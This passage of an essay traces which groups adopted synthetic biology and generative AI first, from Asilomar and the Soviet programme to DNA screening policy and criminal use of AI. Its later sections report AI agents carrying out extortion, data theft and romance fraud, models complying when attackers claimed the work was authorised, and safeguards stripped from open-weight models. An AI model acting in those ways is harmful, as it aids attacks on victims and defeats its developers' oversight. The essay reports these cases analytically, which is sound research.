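Asilomar is an unusual answer to Collingridge's dilemma. The scientists accepted controls before they knew how much harm the technology could do, and the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared. The NIH guidelines included no procedure for revision, so they stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years while the science advanced. Fredrickson, who had issued them, regarded this as a mistake. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979.

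### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was planning to engineer weapons while Western biologists were debating accidents. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. A few months later they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons. The British draft had included inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

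Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, distinguishes two generations of the programme. The first, from about 1928, relied on natural pathogens, and the second, from about 1972, aimed to use genetic engineering to make strains more useful to soldiers. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West, and Zilinskas thinks scientists emphasised the military uses of genetic engineering to get it into the country's laboratories. If so, academics brought the technology to the military, which is the opposite of trickle-down.

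Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that American deception had not affected the Soviet Union's decision to expand its own programme. After President Nixon ended the US programme in November 1969, a double agent went on telling Soviet intelligence that it was continuing in secret.

The 1971 decision shows only what Soviet leaders intended, because nobody had yet published a way to make recombinant DNA. The first military experiment must have come later, but no public document dates it, and the official records remain classified. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked for Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian branch, and even its managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. Secrecy hid an early user, as it did with GCHQ and public-key encryption. The West learned the programme's full size only from senior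 scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The Soviet military probably never made routine use of genetic engineering. The programme had 40 to 50 facilities and had tested 13 biological agents and the means to deliver them. Yet Leitenberg reports that the stockpiles of 1990 still contained only genetically unmodified strains. One explanation is that engineering a better weapon was very hard, even for a state. Another is that generals with tested weapons saw little reason to replace them.

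### Students and amateurs

Hobbyists took up genetic engineering more than thirty years after scientists first made recombinant DNA. In January 2003 MIT ran a short course in which students designed biological devices from standard pieces of DNA. The next year it became a competition between five universities, now called iGEM (International Genetically Engineered Machine), and by the mid-2010s more than 200 teams were entering each year. Most competitors are students with university laboratories and supervisors, so they hardly count as hobbyists.

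Amateurs with no institution behind them began to organise in 2008, when Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell founded the group DIYbio in the Boston area. That December, newspapers reported that Meredith Patterson, a computer programmer in San Francisco, was trying to engineer yogurt bacteria at home that would glow when they detected a toxic chemical. Genspace, a shared laboratory for amateurs, opened in Brooklyn in 2010, and others soon followed.

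Lower prices for DNA and second-hand equipment made the hobby affordable. The shared laboratories helped beginners gain skill, since they could watch more experienced people. In a 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, only 8% of these amateurs worked exclusively at home.

Money and enthusiasm did not always produce a working product. In 2013 a project that began in a Californian community laboratory raised nearly $500,000 from the public to create a glow-in-the-dark plant. The team employed trained biologists but gave up in 2017 without delivering the plant. A different company began selling a glowing petunia in 2024, made with genes from a mushroom that academic scientists had studied for years.

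Legal limits on amateur biology vary by country. American amateurs can do simple experiments without a licence, but in Germany anyone who does genetic engineering outside a licensed laboratory risks a fine of up to €50,000.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Attackers have used pathogens and toxins, but none is known to have used an engineered organism. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult, tried several times in the early 1990s to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but is not known to have made anyone ill. The cult's anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain, even though its chief biologist had done graduate work in virology.

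Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult for a study published in 2011. They judged the cult's biological weapons programme a failure and its chemical weapons programme a much greater success. In March 1995 the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Both programmes had the same money and motive behind them, so the contrast is good evidence that the biological work was harder. However, this is only one group, and a better biologist might have done better.

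The second case is the anthrax letters posted to American journalists and two senators in September and October 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself two years earlier, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Investigators found no sign of genetic engineering.

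If the Justice Department was right, the attacker already had the skill and access because the government had employed him for decades, which would fit the idea that the need for skill keeps outsiders out. But the same panel found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the attacker needed, so the letters support the idea less well than Aum's failures do.

Neither case involved crime for profit. If terrorists count as a separate group, as they did for dynamite and drones, then there are no well-known attempts by profit-seeking criminals, even failed ones.

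### Why criminals stay away

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people have but cannot fully put into words. A beginner following the written steps of a laboratory protocol may still not notice that a culture looks wrong or know which of twenty steps caused a failure. People usually learn such things by working beside someone who already knows them. In the adoption rule, this reliance on tacit knowledge makes skill a higher barrier, and cheaper DNA does not lower it much.

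Experts disagree about how long the need for hands-on skill will remain a barrier. When the US government first issued advice on screening DNA orders, in 2010, some sceptics replied that cheap DNA and published gene sequences had not made misuse much more likely, because novices still lacked tacit knowledge. Epstein and colleagues expect the number of people with the necessary skills to grow with the industry. They also think large language models could substantially lower the expertise required. Researchers at state laboratories already use AI in biology.

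Experts can now do more than they once could. In 2018 Canadian virologists published their construction of horsepox, a virus that other scientists had thought too large and awkward to build. But they were professionals, so their success is weak evidence that a gang could do the same.

Lack of profit may deter criminals from synthetic biology as much as lack of skill. Making drugs is the most obvious way to profit from it. In 2015, scientists at Stanford University engineered yeast to make an opioid, but they calculated that a single dose would take about 4,400 gallons of yeast, so poppies remained far cheaper. A criminal with the skill could also use it to earn a legal salary. Internet fraud became profitable only once enough victims were online, and synthetic biology still offers criminals no comparable source of income.

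Illegal seed sellers have made money from engineered organisms. In 2001 Indian officials discovered thousands of acres of genetically modified cotton in Gujarat, grown from seed that a local company had sold without approval. The company had bred its plants from a variety that somebody else had engineered. If selling an engineered product illegally counts as adopting the technology, criminals adopted it by 2001, before hobbyists. But the question here is whether the difficulty of laboratory work keeps people out, so it is better to count only those who do the engineering themselves, and criminals are not yet among them.

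### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA can refuse to supply dangerous customers. They can screen each order by comparing it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the buyer is. Some firms began screening voluntarily in the early 2000s, and five formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common standards.

Badly drafted law was one reason for the industry to organise. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. Congress acted long before anyone could easily have made the virus, but defined it so broadly that the law arguably covered the one used in smallpox vaccine. A government advisory board recommended repeal in 2006. Like the American ban on carcinogenic food additives, this early rule proved hard to correct.

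General screening remained voluntary for much longer. The 2010 guidance had no legal force, and neither did a wider version in 2023. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened, starting on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered that rule replaced within three months. The replacement took eighteen months, and meanwhile some researchers did not know which rules applied.

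The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding must buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the suppliers' screening systems, whereas under the 2024 framework companies vouched for themselves. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

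| Measure | Who is bound | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US smallpox law (2004) | Everyone in the United States | Binding |
| US controls on listed pathogens and some of their DNA | Anyone who holds or exports them | Binding |
| California law (2022) | California State University, when buying DNA | Binding |
| US screening policy (November 2026) | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Binding in stages; full force in October 2027 |
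| US Senate and House bills | All suppliers, if passed | Pending |
| UK guidance (October 2024) | Nobody | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act (December 2025) | All sellers in the EU, if passed | Proposed |
| New Zealand gene technology bill | Private suppliers, if passed | Stalled |

China has no national guidance on synthesis screening, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to influence foreign companies too, because the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA.

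The new American policy covers most customers but not the ones most relevant to crime. Federally funded organisations make up roughly three-quarters of American buyers, according to estimates in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review. The rest include private companies and individuals, so the policy doesn't bind a hobbyist or a gang. A supplier with both kinds of customer may well screen them all, but the policy doesn't require it.

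Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA as a start and hoped it would push companies to screen everyone. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening only one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Many suppliers want a law that covers the whole market, because firms that skip screening can undercut those that pay for it. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

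Nobody can tell how many criminals have been deterred by screening DNA orders, because a criminal who expects a refusal places no order, and neither does one who has no use for the DNA.

### How much "none so far" is worth

Suppose that criminals could have started using synthetic biology in 2008, when amateurs did, and that every case would have come to light. No case has been found in the 18 years since. If cases occur at random at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in 18 years is e^(−18*r*), which falls below 5% only when *r* is more than about 0.17, or one case every six years. A rate that high is therefore still consistent with the record at the usual 95% level, and it would give an 81% chance of at least one case in the next ten years.

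This is the highest rate compatible with the record, not a forecast, and the true rate may be close to zero. But the limit assumes that every case came to light, and if only half did, it would double. It also assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely while prices fall and more people learn the skills. Smugglers had not yet adopted drones in 2000, but it would have been wrong to conclude that they never would.

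### The order so far

Synthetic biology falls between Cronin's open and closed technologies, because scientists published the methods but few people had the skill to use them. The order was militaries, regulators, hobbyists and then, perhaps, criminals. Two of the six claims fail because regulators acted before both hobbyists and criminals. The first DIYbio group formed 31 years after the Cambridge ordinance, so no reasonable change of definition would reverse their order.

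The military's lead over regulators is much less certain. If the first successful Soviet experiment took place after February 1977, this would be the third claim to fail. Academics preceded all four classes of actor, as they did in computer networks.

| Actor class | First use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Militaries | 1970s, in the Soviet programme; approved in 1971, but the first experiment has no public date | Organised research by the 1980s; no engineered weapons known in the 1990 stockpiles |
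| Hobbyists | 2008; 2003–2004 if iGEM students count | From about 2010, in community laboratories |
| Criminals | None known; 2001 if illegal sales of engineered seed count | None known |
| Terrorists | None known with engineered organisms | None known |
| Regulators, on genetic engineering | June 1976 as a condition of NIH funding; February 1977 for everyone in Cambridge, Massachusetts | From the late 1970s |
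| Regulators, on DNA synthesis | 2004 for smallpox; November 2026 for the current US screening policy | Full force due in October 2027 for US federal grantees; no general US requirement yet |

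## Generative AI among developers and hobbyists

Most people cannot do synthetic biology because laboratory work is hard to learn. Generative AI takes almost no skill to use. People type a request and get text or a picture back. Building the models is expensive and difficult, but the companies and universities that built them sold or released them to almost anyone.

### Company and university laboratories

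In 2014 researchers at the University of Montreal published a way to generate realistic images by training two neural networks against each other, one to make fakes and the other to spot them. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all later language models. OpenAI used it for its GPT series. The company released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, after holding it back for nine months over worries about misuse, and began selling access to the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that Microsoft got an exclusive licence to the underlying technology. OpenAI's marketing used a text adventure game as an example of what customers could build.

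No public record shows that an army or intelligence service was the first customer for any of these models. Defence agencies had funded academic AI research for decades, but, as with ARPANET, funding does not count as use. A government agency could have built a similar model earlier in secret, as GCHQ did with cryptography, but that seems less likely than it was for cryptography because building a large language model takes thousands of specialised chips, as well as researchers whom companies were competing to hire.

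### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a program that runs them. With a hosted model, the file stays on the developer's servers. Users send requests to those servers, which compute the answers, and the developer can charge for an answer, record it or refuse to give it. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the file and runs it on a computer they choose. The developer sees none of the requests and cannot take the file back.

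Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open-source" for models whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Few makers do this, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none fully disclosed its training data.

In terms of the adoption rule, a hosted model is cheap and takes almost no skill to use, but a user with bad intentions risks being banned or reported to the police. An open-weight model is free to download and nobody monitors its use, but it requires a good enough computer and some patience with software. Most law-abiding people will find the hosted model more convenient. Open weights appeal most to people who want privacy, want to tinker, or expect a developer to refuse them service.

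### Face swaps on Reddit

According to Timothy Anderson of Stanford University, somebody opened a Reddit forum on 2 November 2017 for pornographic videos in which AI had pasted female celebrities' faces onto performers' bodies. The forum was named after the user "deepfakes", who had started making the videos and shared the technique with other members. Vice reports that by mid-January 2018 members had written an application that did the technical work. This made face swaps easier for non-experts, roughly as DJI's Phantom had made quadcopters easier to fly. Hern (2018) reported in *Reddit bans 'deepfakes' face-swap porn community* that the forum had almost 100,000 users when Reddit closed it that February.

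According to another article in Vice, some of those users had already moved on from celebrities to former girlfriends and other private people. A year later, anyone could find apps that would "strip" a photographed woman, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). By June 2019, one such app was on sale for $50.

Under the definitions used so far, most of the forum's members were hobbyists rather than offenders, since they were not doing it for money. Few places had a law aimed at fake sexual images at the time, and rules on synthetic media mostly came later. But Samantha Cole, the journalist who first reported on the forum, later argued that men had created deepfakes as a way to own women's bodies. The members' pastime consisted of humiliating people without their consent, which makes them very different from hobbyists who fly model aircraft.

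If the members were offenders, criminals adopted face-swapping at the same time as hobbyists or earlier, and the claim that hobbyists come first is wrong for that use. It still holds for generative AI as a whole, because nobody has found criminals using generative models as early as hobbyists did. In May 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a small text generator, and hobbyists were soon training it to invent cards for the game *Magic: The Gathering*.

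The pair therefore holds either way, but it would have been useless as a warning. A government that saw hobbyists swapping faces in late 2017 and expected a delay before the harm began would have been wrong, because the first known users were already causing it. The early computer intruders were similarly hard to classify, though most of them were mainly curious about the machines.

### A text game and its replacements

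Nick Walton launched AI Dungeon in April 2019, according to *2019* from 50 Years of Text Games. Players typed whatever they wanted their character to do, and a language model wrote what happened next. A better version, based on the full GPT-2, followed in December. It drew 100,000 players in its first week and more than a million six weeks later, according to Bicknell in *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Wired gives 100,000 for the first month, but even by that lower count, individuals were using generative AI on a large scale three years before ChatGPT. Most of them played the game rather than tinkering with it, though one told Wired they had written more than a million words with its help.

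In July 2020 Walton's company, Latitude, added GPT-3, hosted by OpenAI, to AI Dungeon. In April 2021 OpenAI's new monitoring system showed that some players were prompting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and OpenAI demanded immediate action. *OpenAI and Filters*, the company's own account, describes a choice between quickly building a filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked even ordinary fantasy violence. Latitude built its own, and players complained that it flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". The company also banned some players by mistake and had staff read private stories until August 2021. Some of the offending text had come from the models, whose training data contained similar material.

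OpenAI could not have done any of this while the game ran only on GPT-2, because it had given that model away. The episode shows that a company that hosts a model has a lot of power over its customers, who may have to carry out its wishes clumsily.

A group of volunteers soon gave unhappy players an alternative. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3. In a retrospective a year later, EleutherAI (2021) called the effort "our little hobby project". Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The volunteers released two GPT-Neo models in March 2021 and the larger GPT-J in June. By the group's own account, GPT-J performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size, although OpenAI's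 largest version was nearly thirty times bigger than GPT-J.

Hobbyists could not normally afford to train such models. Google lent EleutherAI specialised chips through a research programme, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied more computing power in exchange for public thanks and the release of the finished models. Support like this can let hobbyists adopt a technology earlier than the adoption rule would predict from its price and their own budgets.

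On 16 June 2021, about two months after OpenAI's intervention, the story-writing service NovelAI released a model built on GPT-J. KoboldAI, a free program for running such models at home, could import AI Dungeon adventures, which suggests its makers had that game's players in mind.

### Image generators and the LLaMA leak

EleutherAI's members were also generating images from written descriptions by mid-2021, and one program on their chat server had produced more than 35,000. The hobby grew much larger in 2022. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April as a hosted model with a waiting list. In August, Stability AI and a research group at a Munich university released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model whose weights anyone could download and run on a good gaming computer. Hughes and colleagues describe communities that formed around a cheap method of retraining models on home equipment.

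Language models took another half a year to reach the same point. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, CyberScoop reports, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. A week after that, Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released a free program that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Meta's restriction had kept hobbyists out for only days, and in July the company let almost anyone download the next version.

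| What hobbyists made | First use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2015, with small published models | December 2019, with AI Dungeon |
| Face-swap video | Late 2017 | January 2018, once an application did the technical work |
| Pictures from descriptions | By early 2021 | August 2022, with Stable Diffusion |
| Altered language models | 2021, with retrained versions of GPT-J | From April 2023, after the LLaMA leak |

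### From altered models to illicit services

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous or abusive requests. Anyone who has the weights can try to undo that training, and many people publish the result. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count the language models without working safeguards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The site held about 700,000 models in June 2024, and installing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would have taken 13 years.

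The researchers used the models' ancestry instead. Most shared models derive from older ones, and their descriptions often name the parent and the training data. A model probably lacks safeguards if its parent lacked them, or if somebody trained it on examples with all refusals removed. The team collected 17,104 likely candidates and linked each to its known parents and training data. It then trained a classifier on 2,436 models whose status was already clear, half with safeguards and half without.

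The classifier flagged 11,598 models. As a check, the team asked 84 of them 55 harmful questions and concluded that the classifier had flagged all 84 correctly. Models without safeguards answered 69% of the questions on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

The total is higher than the number of models people had altered. About three-quarters (8,647) were compressed copies, made so that a model will fit on an ordinary computer. Others were original releases, including GPT-J and a model from the French company Mistral, both published without safeguards. The Mistral model was the most downloaded on the list, with almost 20 million downloads. The growth is more informative. The number of new models without safeguards rose from 42 in April 2023, the month after the LLaMA leak, to 872 in March 2025.

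Criminals picked up some of this work. Lin and colleagues found 32 posts on three underground forums that mentioned models from their list, and some sellers claimed that chatbots such as WormGPT ran on GPT-J. If that is true, a model that volunteers had built partly for safety research was used in a criminal product about two years later. However, the evidence is the sellers' own claims, and they had a reason to exaggerate to attract customers.

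The study's summary mentions "hundreds of malicious applications", but the detailed counts add up to 57 (43 websites and 14 free programs). Most offered erotic role-play, which is often legal between adults, although journalists had found scenarios of child sexual abuse on at least one of the sites.

In a later count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 repackaged copies from January 2024 to March 2026. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a free tool automated most of the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The adoption rule predicts such an increase when the work requires less skill, though most of the people involved may still be hobbyists. About 61% of producers published only one model.

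10a Labs classed 25% of the 1,643 programs it found using such models as malicious, compared with 6% (14 of 229) in the earlier study by Lin and colleagues. The two studies defined "malicious" differently. Lin and colleagues had two people check each program, whereas 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier without human checks. The higher share therefore does not necessarily mean that misuse grew. Neither study's percentage measures how many people used the programs or what they used them for.

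Criminals also get generative AI without going through hobbyists. Hughes and colleagues find that the cybercrime underground mostly adopts mainstream products. In early 2026, users of Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, made sexualised and violent pictures of real people without altering the tool. Grok's developer hosted the model, so it could have blocked those requests from the start, but did not.

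### Open-weight models in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in hacking skills between the leading open-weight model and the best hosted ones. These lags roughly measure how long developers can control access to a new ability by logging and banning users.

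Hobbyists at home are further behind. Ergo has more than a trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. 10a Labs found that people who remove safeguards work mostly on much smaller models, commonly those with three to eight billion parameters. Anyone can rent a machine big enough for the larger models, but that costs money and usually leaves a record with the company that owns the machine.

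## Generative AI among criminals

The earliest reported crime involving generative AI took place in March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. It is harder to say when criminals began using the technology routinely, because researchers who read crime forums and companies that investigate attacks describe the years since then very differently.

### From a telephone call to WormGPT

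In 2019, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a Hungarian account because he thought his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company, had asked for it by phone. The insurer Euler Hermes told *The Wall Street Journal* that thieves had used AI software to imitate the executive's voice. Euler Hermes did not name the company and no recording has become public, so the caller may have been a good mimic. If so, the first criminal use of generative AI may have been a $35 million fraud in January 2020, in which investigators in the United Arab Emirates also suspected a cloned voice. Hobbyists had been using generative AI since 2015, before either fraud.

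OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 21 December a user of an underground forum posted a short encryption program, the first he had written, and said OpenAI's software had helped him finish it. Eight days later another user described recreating known malware with ChatGPT. The security firm Check Point found the posts and published them in January 2023. They are evidence of experiments, not attacks. Criminals were about seventy years behind hobbyists with drones but at most three weeks behind with ChatGPT, which suggests that the hobbyists' lead shrinks when a company opens a hosted model to everybody on the same day.

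WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals as having no safeguards, went on sale in June 2023 and closed that August, and its seller complained about the publicity. It was probably not the first such product, since Hughes and colleagues quote a forum advertisement for a similar one from the first three months of 2023. They also found fewer than 25 threads discussing WormGPT at any one time. The apparent developers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot later admitted that anyone could get equal or better results by using prompts to bypass ordinary ChatGPT's restrictions.

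### Reading the crime forums

Advertisements show what people hoped to sell, but are limited evidence of what buyers did with it. Hughes and colleagues, a team led from the University of Cambridge, tried to find out by reading what forum users told each other. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages, collected over more than 15 years, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI model write it. They found 808,526 threads (a first post and its replies) with at least one match, and kept the 97,895 that began in November 2022 or later, the latest from 10 December 2025.

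The total number of threads is a poor measure of how many criminals used AI, because one mention of a search term was enough to include a thread, and the terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt". The team used an open-weight language model to sort the threads, and it put 97.3% of them in the "other" category, outside the discussions of AI-assisted programming and hacking that the team was looking for.

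Two researchers then read 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, 300 from topics that a statistical program had identified, and 2,603 that the language model had picked out. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. About 80% of the model's picks were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong subcategory. According to the team, the model's selection alone would have been "wholly misleading" because it was full of long debates about programming and missed more common uses of AI that appeared in the other samples.

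Up to the end of 2025, the researchers found that forum users were excited about AI but had little success with it. Users asked for free access to criminal chatbots and speculated about the future of hacking, but beginners did not report building working tools with these chatbots. People who could already program said that AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary code and often in their legitimate jobs. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw. When one user posted instructions for disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that malware like this would give security analysts very little work.

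Forum users got more out of AI when they were selling text or pictures. They filled spam websites with generated articles to earn ad money, sold generated e-books, and produced messages and images for romance scams. These schemes earn very little per item, and often only a few hundred dollars a week in total, so the people running them relied on automation long before ChatGPT. In early 2025, one seller of fake sexual content described answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on video calls with a false face.

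Some of these users also complained that AI was hurting their business. Search engines had begun answering questions with AI summaries, which reduced traffic to spam sites, and scammers thought lonely people were turning to chatbots instead of them. This resembles saturation, the last stage of the start-up framework.

Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the methods worked and people no longer needed advice. Discussion of criminal chatbots also declined, from early 2024, which they interpret as a sign of disappointment. Both interpretations are plausible, but they depend on reading the threads, because the two declines look alike in the thread counts.

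### The forums in 2026

The team later extended its sample to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. If both searches were equally thorough, about 11,000 matching threads appeared each month in the added period, compared with 2,600 a month before. Part of the increase may come from older threads in which somebody mentioned AI only later.

From January 2026, forum users widely adopted Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for programming, at about the same time as programmers in legitimate companies. Most of the code was still generic, and beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful. AI help had become a "new baseline rather than a gold rush". People announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they could not make money from them. In one typical thread, fraudsters mentioned topping up their income with low-paid manual work.

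There was some discussion of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, but people mostly used them for dull maintenance and running fake accounts. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026, and their main advice to governments and companies is "don't panic".

The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for the earlier period. The researchers read only 575 threads closely, and the language model had picked most of them, so the sample probably leans towards programming, a bias they had warned about. They also acknowledge that studying open forums leaves out private groups and the most serious criminals. They think a real breakthrough would still have appeared on the forums as tools and services for sale. Earlier innovations spread this way, but a gang that makes millions from a method has good reason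 not to sell it.

Adoption here means routine use, whether or not it is profitable. Criminals on open forums were routinely using AI to write code by January 2026 at the latest.

### What developers and investigators see

Companies that host models can read what their users type. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only accounts with enough detail to classify, and scores the risk of each from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

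Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise. Their scores measure how worrying an account was and do not predict whether its attacks would succeed, so a user who built working malware could score highly without any known victim. The 832 accounts also include at least one state espionage operation, so not all the users were criminals. The figures are good evidence that the banned users were asking for more dangerous help, but weaker evidence that crime was increasing. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

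Anthropic had described a more alarming case in August 2025. A single criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. This is the first well-documented case of a criminal letting an AI agent carry out much of an extortion campaign.

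By the following year, several groups were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another victim, a technology provider, lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. The attackers often left the details to the model and did not understand the systems they had entered. Some ran their attacks on AI accounts stolen from their victims, who paid for the computing.

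The same publication describes a fraud that needed no hacking. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were fake personas run by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or more than 90 per customer. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio hired people for the video calls, which Claude could not make. Each conversation resembled ordinary role-play, so the studio rarely had to get around a refusal from Claude.

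The security firm Cisco Talos collected records of attackers' requests to AI programming tools, which often save them on the user's computer. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports that beginners made malicious programs that worked but were limited and hard to improve, while advanced users built "astonishing capabilities". Safeguards gave little protection. Most of the time, an attacker told the model that the work was authorised, and it complied.

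Google's investigators have reported a steady escalation in attackers' use of AI. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a post by a member of the team, reports that in May 2026 Google identified, for the first time, a criminal exploiting a previously unknown software flaw with a program that it believed AI had helped to develop. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible sign of such an ability on the forums. According to Townsend's summary of the team's September findings, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), both criminals and states are increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. That month, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials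 in Under Six Hours* (2026) described one such attack by a financially motivated actor.

The newest warning is the least useful for establishing when criminals began using generative AI. On 5 December 2026, the FBI announced in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running largely automated campaigns since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means AI, a term required by a presidential order, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI did not say who was responsible. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) attributes two campaigns to particular groups, both linked to China and at least one aligned with the state. Some of the other attackers may well be criminals, but the warning provides no evidence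 that they are.

### Different people or a real disagreement?

Much of the conflict between the forum researchers and the companies arises because they observed different people. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 criminals try AI and 50 build something dangerous with it. A random sample of 600 would include about three of those 50, and they would be easy to overlook. A threat report, in which an AI developer or security firm describes misuse it has observed, would cover almost only those 50. Anthropic cautions that its September cases "aren't typical misuse".

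Timing explains less of the difference between the forum findings and the reported cases. Most of the forum material dates from before 2026, while the ShinyHunters and dating-app cases came to light afterwards. But the researchers extended their sample to July 2026, so it overlaps with the dating-app case and part of the period that Anthropic's report covers, and they still found agents doing mainly dull work.

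The sources seem to disagree about whether skill still matters. Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, which means skill accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in those scores. But Hughes and colleagues, like Biasini, think that skill largely determines what an attacker gets out of AI.

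The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Beginners who gave up after an afternoon were unlikely to be banned and documented in enough detail to be classified, and leaving failures out of a sample usually makes skill look less important. The score also does not measure success. The ShinyHunters case suggests that the two camps may mean different things by skill. The attackers did not need to understand each victim's computers, but they knew which data was valuable and how to frighten a company into paying for it. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that programming was never the main obstacle in cybercrime, and that organisation and business sense matter more.

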